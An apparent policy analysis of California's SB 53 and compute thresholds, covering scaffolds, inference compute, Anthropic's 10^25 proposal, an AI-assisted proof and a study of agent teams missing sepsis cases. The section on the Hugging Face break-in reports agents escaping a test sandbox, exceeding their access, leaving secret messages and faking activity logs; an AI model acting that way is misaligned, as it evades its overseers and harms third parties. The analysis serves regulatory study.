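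ARC-AGI-3 is the main evidence against the idea that gains from scaffolds fade in newer models. GPT-6 Astra is newer than either Opus model and gained 45 points from a different scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% only with the provider adapter. Much of this gain, however, comes from keeping reasoning that the standard scaffold deletes and the model could have reused. Training cannot make a model remember deleted text, so this kind of gain may last. It takes little skill to obtain, though, because OpenAI offers both features as settings.

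The gains from a builder's own ideas seem to last until developers catch up on that kind of task. Schema reached 95.4% in July 2026. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 99.9% with only the developer's own features, so the lead lasted less than two months. Builders keep gaining new leads on harder tasks, and better models can widen them. Davidson and colleagues noted that many techniques work only once a model is capable enough to use them.

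A lead of two months may still matter to a law, because catching up may not bring the improved model within its scope. If the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use tools takes 10^24 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP gains the skill but closes only 2% of the gap to California's threshold, so it remains outside the law.

### Dividing the credit for a proof

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008. It concerns how often a computer must read its input, a long string of zeros and ones, to answer a yes-or-no question. A quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one when the string has certain hidden patterns. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer has no such advantage on most random strings.

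If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while no other bit has an influence above 0.02. The conjecture is that some bit has a fairly large influence, however long the string is, unless the polynomial is nearly constant. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat until little uncertainty remains. The number of reads grows as a fixed power of T.

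The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran its own research system on its own infrastructure, using several copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system produced a complete proof on the third day of the run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. David Turturean of PSI wrote the paper, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026). The proof builds on ideas from earlier mathematicians, and four researchers at Stanford had proved a special case in August.

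Anthropic contributed the model, and PSI contributed the scaffold, the computers and the people who chose the problem and set up the run. How much each contribution mattered is unknown. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, credits both PSI and Claude. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he adds that he does not know what role PSI's proprietary scaffold played compared with the model. He was surprised that the conjecture was not among the many problems OpenAI's AI had solved a few weeks earlier, and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If OpenAI did try and fail, PSI may have succeeded because of its own system or because of Anthropic's model.

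Separating the internal model's contribution from that of PSI's system would take control runs with the same problem and token budget. The internal model would run in a plain loop with access to Lean, and a weaker public model would run in PSI's system, several times each. Suppose the internal model found the proof in six of ten runs with PSI's system and in one of ten with the plain loop, and the weaker model never found it. PSI's system would then have made success six times as likely but been useless without Anthropic's model, so splitting the credit by percentage would describe the result poorly.

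It would also help to know how many tokens the run used, how many earlier runs failed and what hints the staff gave. Anthropic's work on HAWK is some evidence that its models can do original research without a third party's scaffold, though in a different field and with some help from a human researcher.

### Teams of agents can behave less safely

Scaffolds also affect how reliably a model follows rules. In the banking tests, the same model ranked first at following the rules when a reviewer checked its work and last when it had to search for them.

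*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Claude models. In one experiment, an agent had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agent was told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

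No agent could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of $1,445 even with no false alarms. Keeping the average to $1,000 meant treating at most 14 patients and so missing at least half the cases.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a manager divided the program among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

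The second experiment used a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The order reversed, with Mythos Preview having the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models having gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing its model alone, or even by testing a team on the other task.

The main cause in the sepsis experiment was diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team kept to their own parts, so they were less likely to run the whole program on real patient data, notice that it was missing cases or try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. In the recommender experiment, the behaviours explained much less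 of the difference, and they helped explain it consistently for only one model.

Group chats and peer review among the agents didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document before dividing the work. In the sepsis experiment, this made the teams as cautious as the single agent.

The experiments are limited to one company's models and, in the two software tasks, to one basic form of team. They also assume that the single agent's choice is the right one. A team that missed more sepsis cases also saved more money, one of its stated goals, although few hospitals would accept that trade. The goals were deliberately made impossible to meet together, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary teams go wrong.

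Still, both the division of labour that caused the problem and the remedy were part of the scaffold. Ansari distinguishes between the developer, the company that deploys a model, the user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold for it, because each can create different risks. A third-party builder could name a safety lead with a few lines of instructions, but neither California's law nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models requires the builder to do so.

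## What California's line missed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. The break-in seems to have gone unreported mainly because it did too little harm. In December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models fall outside the law because they are below its compute threshold.

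### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, apparently to do better on the test. METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents ran on at least two models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* names one as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes another as a more capable, unreleased model.

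METR's investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Their counts are therefore better evidence of the attack's scale than of what allowed it to happen.

### Which part of SB 53 the break-in failed to meet

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 has more than one threshold, and no official has publicly specified which one he meant. Developers must report an event only if it is a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. The definition of "frontier models" includes the 10^26 line, so an event can fall outside the reporting requirement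 because of what happened, the model's training compute, or both.

The statute, in AGORA's copy, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
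- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The break-in resembled a catastrophic risk in every respect except size. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of dangerous conduct. But there are no reports that anybody was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below the law's $1 billion threshold. That rules out the first three kinds of incident, regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used to train the models.

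The rule on deception is a closer call. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's findings, agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the behaviour did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not define how large an increase is material.

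This argument seems to have received little attention. Snow testified before METR published its report in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion as grounds for a report. KQED's summary of the reporting duty also leaves out deception.

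It is harder to tell whether the models met the compute definition. The Assembly's paper treats them as frontier models but gives no training compute for either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of threat that requires an incident report, but the remark makes at least as much sense if she meant the compute threshold.

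The state's later responses mostly point to harm. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asking for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents. He wanted the definition to cover the recent incidents "from large frontier developers", which implies that the state already considered those companies subject to the law. But a company can be a frontier developer because of one model and have an incident with another, so this does not prove that the models at Hugging Face were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

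The incident probably did not meet the law's harm requirement, and the model may also have fallen below the compute threshold. Widening the definition of an incident would not extend the law to models below that threshold. The table assumes that lawmakers make loss of control reportable even without injury and leave the compute definition unchanged.

| Training compute of the model | What its agents do | Must the developer report it now? | Under the wider definition? |
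|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | break into a company, injuring nobody | no, unless the deception rule applies | yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | escape control and injure a hospital patient | yes | yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | break into a company, injuring nobody | no | no |
| 8 × 10^25 | escape control and injure a hospital patient | no | no |

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 might have covered this kind of incident, but it also had a compute threshold, so his claim depends on figures that OpenAI would have to supply.

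OpenAI did notify authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change would probably have covered the break-in if the models were above California's line.

### Agents that OpenAI ran itself

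No third-party builder took part in the break-in. OpenAI trained the models, set up the test, reduced the safety restrictions and ran the agents on its own computers. The case is therefore not direct evidence about start-ups that rent a model, build a powerful agent on it and have no duties to the state. If OpenAI's models were above California's line, the company already had to address the risks of internal use in its published framework.

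It was still a case of system-level capability, because hundreds of agents worked with tools over several days and could pass on what they had learned. A test in which one copy of the model answers questions would not have shown what such a group could do. If 700 agents each had only a 0.5% chance of finding a useful step, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one found it would be 97%. The real agents were not independent, since they could read each other's messages. Those messages could make them more effective, because one success could help all of them, or less effective, because they might all follow the same bad idea.

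The effect of the number of agents is unknown. Measuring it would require controlled runs, with one agent given the same total number of tokens as the group, and with a weaker model in the same set-up. Without those runs, the break-in is evidence that a capable model with a lot of inference compute can do serious damage, but not that inference compute made up for a shortage of training compute.

The case is more informative about detection. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI had every log and controlled every machine on its side. A developer that rents its model to thousands of companies sees much less of what their scaffolds do, and might learn of a similar attack only from the victim. GovAI's brief recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions, which would help most in cases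 like this. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is counted only from when the developer discovers the incident.

### Frontier Claude models below 10^26

McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were below California's line of 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier. The models below the line therefore included some of the most capable available, not just the smaller, cheaper ones that a developer usually sells alongside its best model.

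Under SB 53, none of those models is a frontier model. Even if other models make Anthropic a frontier developer, the law does not require it to publish transparency reports on these models or to report critical safety incidents involving them.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' infrastructure, according to the California State Assembly's paper. If those models were below the 10^26 compute line, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the incidents even if somebody had been hurt. McCandlish also wrote that California's review, published in November, found that relying on the compute line alone had kept such incidents out of scope. This finding is compatible with the explanation based on harm, because an incident can be out of scope both because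 the model is below the line and because nobody was hurt.

McCandlish gave no figures by model, so outsiders cannot check his statement or see how far below the line each model was. The statement is probably true, because he has inside knowledge and it is unflattering for a company to say that a safety law misses its best products, though the disclosure also supports Anthropic's campaign for a lower line of 10^25. The state learned of the gap because an Anthropic employee chose to write a post. SB 53 gives it no routine way to find out that a highly capable model is just under the threshold.

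Newsom raised part of this problem when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

### Better training or more inference

McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent gain in capability, which is a separate problem from inference. If better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with a third as much compute each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP at first could be matched with 2.2 × 10^25 two years later and 7.4 × 10^24 a year after that. Models of the same ability would fall below California's line and then the EU's without any extra inference. A lower threshold would catch such models for a while. It would do much less about a weaker model that catches up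 through heavy inference, because the amount of inference can change every day.

In practice the two causes are hard to separate. Better algorithms include better reinforcement learning for long reasoning, and much of its benefit appears only when a customer pays for the extra tokens. Calling a model "at the frontier" also assumes some inference budget. A Claude model could match the best competitors when it reasons for an hour but fall behind when it has to answer immediately.

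Comparing a 2026 Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations to an older model trained with more could help separate the effects of better training and inference compute. Both models would run in the same scaffold, once with 30,000 tokens per task and once with 3 million. If the newer model did better at both limits, better training would be enough to explain its advantage. If it did better only at the higher limit, its advantage would also depend on inference compute, even though training had taught it to use the extra tokens. Anthropic could run this comparison, but outsiders would need to know each model's training compute to choose the pair.

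It is also unclear how Anthropic counted training compute. Suppose it trained a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and used another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to have larger models write practice problems and solutions for that model. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if that inference counts as part of training, and 7 × 10^25 if it doesn't. SB 53 leaves this open, so two honest developers could put the same model on opposite sides of the 10^26 line.

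A model trained just below California's threshold needs little extra inference to match one trained at it. The experiments on long reasoning and repeated sampling suggest that a model trained with a tenth as much compute as a similar model needs 10 to 100 times as much inference per task to match it. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold, would need only two to four times as much, which a customer could get by raising a single setting. This holds only for the kinds of tasks tested, such as mathematics and programming, but they are close to the skills that worried the state in 2026.

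### The governor's order and the November report

In August, OpenAI was among the first to ask for changes to SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against the law the year before, and it said such safeguards need "meaningful compute" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One expert suggested that the new rules could also hold back smaller competitors. Such monitoring would address what went wrong in the Hugging Face test, including anything the agents did with a large inference budget, but only for models the law covers.

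Newsom's order in September set a deadline of 16 November for recommendations on amending the state's AI safety laws. Apart from the new definition of an incident, he asked for advice on three measures:

- independent organisations stationed inside large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already have to produce
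- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, points out that some of these ideas come from SB 1047. Lawmakers had also considered requiring independent audits in SB 53, starting in 2030, but they dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

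The order does not mention the compute line, and all of its requests concern frontier models or the companies that develop them. If the legislature adopted every measure but kept the current definitions, the duties for frontier models would still not cover a capable Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Another part of the order could do more about scaffolds. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 May 2027 for certifying independent verification organisations under a law he had just signed. That law concerns reviews of "AI models and systems", and a system can include the tools and software around a model. The agency could therefore ask verifiers to test agents in realistic scaffolds with large token budgets, although the order does not require it to.

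The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and the design of regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Its recommendations are broader than the order's requests. According to the Governor of California's office, the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards itself and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

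The governor's office says that "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards. Read literally, that would make the compute line irrelevant to those standards. They would cover third-party builders, including a start-up that trains nothing and builds an agent on a rented model, as well as the small firms and university spin-offs that the compute line was supposed to exempt. But testing "through all stages of model training" makes sense mainly for companies that train models, so the phrase may mean all model developers, or only the large ones. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, describes the shutdown power as a measure for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic when they refuse to contain a system themselves. A bill will have to define which companies it covers. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's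 report on carrying out SB 53, lists that choice among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

Testing through deployment is the recommendation most relevant to inference, because a developer may add tools and raise token limits after release, and a test at that stage could cover those changes. The test's value would still depend on the inference budget and scaffold that the standards require. The shutdown power is more clearly limited, because a developer can cut off a builder who rents its model but cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

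Legislation may come soon, as Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). California has already acted against OpenAI without needing SB 53's reporting rules. The state sued the company on 16 November, arguing that its poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). But a lawsuit punishes a company for an incident that is already public, so the state could still miss a similar one that both the developer and the victim kept quiet.

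## Proposals to lower the training-compute line or add a margin

The simplest way to cover capable models that fall below the training-compute line is to lower it. Anthropic has campaigned for a line at 10^25 FLOP since June 2026, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators leave a margin of about a factor of ten for later improvements. Anthropic's line would cover any of the Claude models missed by California's law that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It would only partly solve the inference problem, because on some tasks extra inference improves performance much more than a tenfold increase in training compute would.

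### A filter with room to spare

Heim and Koessler link training compute to harm in three loose steps: compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities, and abilities predict harm. Harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that such a crude measure should trigger only cheap or reversible duties. For example, a developer might have to guard a large model's weights from the start, but should be able to relax its security if tests find nothing worrying. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency does the expensive work only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

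They argue that a regulator should set the line by looking at what finished products such as ChatGPT can do, not at the raw pre-trained model. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. The regulator could then lower the line by "an order of magnitude or so" to allow for improvements nobody has invented yet.

Suppose products first become worrying when the model inside them took 10^26 FLOP to train. A tenfold margin would put the line at 10^25 FLOP. The margin has to cover only future improvements, because the judgement about today's products already includes today's tools and prompts. But if better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, they would use up the margin in about two years, leaving nothing for improvements in inference or scaffolds.

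### How the forecast has held up

Before OpenAI released o1, Heim and Koessler thought a modest margin would be enough. They considered later improvements unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a high-effort version of o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o, scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI thinks that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

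California and the EU do count this kind of training, but it adds little to the total. A developer that has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10% ends up with a much better model, and its total of 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP is still well below California's line.

Inference at deployment adds to the gain. The experiments suggest that extra inference can make up for a hundredfold shortfall in training compute on mathematics, programming and science questions with definite answers. Heim and Koessler had doubted there would be a gain that large. Their forecast looks right for medical questions, where extra tokens did almost nothing, but it was probably wrong for hacking, which resembles programming and is one of the skills that lawmakers worry about most.

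The part of their forecast about relative ability has been more accurate. They expected some improvements to work best on larger models, which would keep the ranking of models by ability much the same, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fit that pattern on harder benchmarks. This ranking matters to a law that depends on which models are the most advanced, as the EU's does. It matters much less to California's law, which is about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, because a model that can cause such harm is no less dangerous when a larger one could cause it more easily.

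Epoch AI still supports using compute to choose which models deserve scrutiny, partly because the most capable ones will probably keep coming from the largest compute budgets. But it doubts that moving the line is enough, because developers keep finding new ways to use compute, and nobody understands well how much ability each of them adds. If better pre-training were the only change, regulators could update the line from time to time.

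### Anthropic's line at 10^25

Anthropic (2026) made its proposal in June in a document called the Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

- they develop models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

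A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. According to the framework, the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and a capability threshold might then make sense.

Anthropic's proposed duties are heavier than California's. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter duties call for a higher line, other things being equal. Anthropic combines stricter duties with a lower line, which is defensible because the proposal also has a condition on company size.

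It is not entirely clear which of a developer's models would be covered. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the framework calls for the risk reports to cover every model the developer serves to outside customers. Suppose a large company sells a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that becomes very good at hacking when it can use 50 million tokens. The company would have to include that model in its risk reports under the framework's wording, but not if the 10^25 FLOP limit applied, which would leave the model in the same position as one just under California's line today.

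The closest thing to a bill is a confidential draft that Politico published on 16 October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft represented the framework's proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it translated those ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

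The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft largely keeps the state laws' definitions but adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers.

Anthropic's draft could also have reduced coverage. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would override state laws that govern frontier AI, including SB 53. Under California's rules, a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $300 million a year and spends $600 million on research must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. If the federal law used the framework's size test and replaced the state's rules, the start-up would not have to do either. Stanciuc (2026)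 reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

Hashim also objects that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so it presumably could not require them to test a model with a large inference budget or a good scaffold. An evaluator could give a model five attempts at each task, find nothing and stop. Lowering the line would send more models to evaluators, but that would help little if their tests are weak.

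### Sacks's objection and the company-size test

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft the day after it leaked. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The word "eventually" suggests he meant companies that will cross the 10^25 line later. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces part of his post, takes him to mean start-ups far below that line, which can't be right because the draft doesn't cover them.

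Sacks has a point if compute is the only cost counted. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips for a 10^25 run at about $7 million in 2024, and they cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate the same run would cost about $1 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. The figure excludes staff and failed experiments, but those would have to be very expensive to stop start-ups from reaching the line.

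Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the line is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so it could cover developers of less capable systems. He also argued that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

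The obvious reply is that Anthropic's proposal exempts small companies, whatever they train. Newcomer remarks that, with thresholds of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, these are "not exactly mom-and-pop" companies. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) counts five companies that now meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The true number may be higher, since the list includes no Chinese companies.

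"Most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration for now, and probably for some years. The size test is not a permanent answer, because the framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, but AI companies' revenue could easily grow faster than prices. 陈 argues that established companies can adapt to the rules most cheaply, while later entrants face a high cost to get in. This related point holds up better against the reply than Sacks's own version does.

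There is also a drafting problem that could prove Sacks partly right. A company might earn $600 million a year from an AI coding assistant and fine-tune an open-weight model that somebody else trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The framework's section on scope doesn't settle whether that company "develops" a model requiring more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law raises the same question about Airbnb and Qwen, but the framework's line is ten times lower, so more open-weight models will exceed it.

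The size test also exempts companies that a safety regulator might want to monitor. A laboratory with 50 employees could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights without being subject to Anthropic's rules.

### How far the line would have to fall

If extra inference replaces some amount of training compute, the line has to fall by the same factor to catch the same capability:

- line needed = original line ÷ training compute that the extra inference replaces

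Lowering California's 10^26 line by a factor of 10 would put it at 10^25, a factor of 100 at 10^24, and a factor of 1,000 at 10^23.

It is harder to estimate how many models a lower line would cover. The Center for Data Innovation reports Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, or about tenfold every year and a half. The number of models above 10^25 in 2027 should therefore be close to the number above 10^26 a year and a half later. Interpolating between the two projections suggests that each tenfold cut in the line would multiply the number of models covered by about 2.6.

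| Training compute that extra inference replaces | Line needed | Chip rental for a run at the line, 2024 prices | Notable models above it by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10^26 | $70 million | 30 | 200 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | $7 million | 80 | 530 |
| 100 times | 10^24 | $700,000 | 210 | 1,400 |
| 1,000 times | 10^23 | $70,000 | 550 | 3,700 |

Only the counts in the top row are Epoch AI's. The others are rough extrapolations that assume all developers increase their compute at the same pace. The counts near the bottom are probably too low, because the projection covers only notable models and a model that costs $70,000 to train will often go unnoticed. The counts also include older models that few people still use.

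A tenfold cut looks manageable, especially with a size test that keeps the number of covered companies small. A hundredfold cut without a size test would be difficult, because it would cover about 210 models by 2027, nearly six for each of the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit this August. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and many of the models covered at 10^24 FLOP would pose no such risk.

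A threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations would exclude hardly any general-purpose models, because the European Commission uses that figure as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. It would cover GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained with about three times that much compute.

A single line also has to allow for the task where inference helps most. If extra inference is worth a 100-fold increase in training compute in programming but almost nothing in medicine, a line at 10^24 covers a mediocre medical model because a different model might do much better at code. The least burdensome way to handle this is to require very little from developers of models just above the line, perhaps a one-page notice to the regulator, and to reserve risk reports and outside evaluations for models that look worrying. That is close to what Heim and Koessler meant by a filter.

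The margin changes if it is measured from today's leading models instead of California's line. If those models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, as Sacks assumes, a line at 10^25 is 100 times lower. In mathematics and programming, extra inference can reliably make up for a training-compute shortfall of up to about that size, so a regulator worried about inference would choose roughly the gap that Sacks complains about.

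### What a lower line leaves alone

Suppose a large company releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in January. Anthropic's proposal would require the company to test it, publish the results and have an outside evaluator review them. California currently requires none of this for that model. In March, another company builds a scaffold that raises the model's success on a dangerous task from 13% to 95%, about as much as Schema added to GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games. The training compute is still 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the change crosses no line and the regulator isn't notified.

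The developer's next risk report might mention the scaffold, since Anthropic wants these reports to discuss material changes in capabilities and to give a representative picture of what the developer knows about its models. But the developer may not know about the scaffold, and the report could be months away, while Schema's lead on the puzzle games lasted less than two months. The framework's requirement for a new system card, a public document on a model's abilities and risks, depends on what the developer itself deploys, so another company's scaffold would not trigger it. A legislature could also attach these reporting duties to a line at 10^26, since lowering the line only changes how many models they apply to.

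A margin of any size also fails to cover the company that built the scaffold. Physical Superintelligence ran its system on a model that Anthropic had trained. If a company like it does no training of its own, its training compute is zero, which is below both 10^26 and 10^23.

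## Proposals to count inference compute in the threshold

Lowering the training-compute threshold doesn't account for how people use a model after training, so several researchers have suggested counting inference compute as well. It is hard to decide which inference compute to count, because a single task uses very little compared with training, and the total across all tasks depends mostly on how many customers the model has.

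### One task or all of them

The example model from earlier has 10^11 parameters and took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it processes. If a company sets 1,000 agents to work on one problem and each uses 10 million tokens, the whole job takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is under 0.2% of the model's training compute. Adding this to the total would change nothing in practice, since the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by 30%.

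A much smaller inference job can still make a large difference to what a model can do. The experiments on long reasoning and repeated sampling suggest that using about 25 times more inference on a task makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute. For a model of this size that normally reasons for 30,000 tokens, 25 times more is 750,000 tokens, or 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP. If the model took 10^25 FLOP to train, matching that gain through training would take another 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 600 million times as much compute as the inference. Adding inference FLOP to training FLOP one for one would therefore leave the total almost unchanged, despite the gain in capability.

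Counting all use has the opposite problem. The example model's total would reach California's threshold of 10^26 after about 5 × 10^14 tokens. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that outside developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models by October. At that rate, 5 × 10^14 tokens take about 11 days. The comparison is rough because several models of different sizes share Google's traffic. Still, a popular model that mostly drafts emails could cross the threshold within weeks without becoming more capable, while one criminal group's use of the same model would stay far below it.

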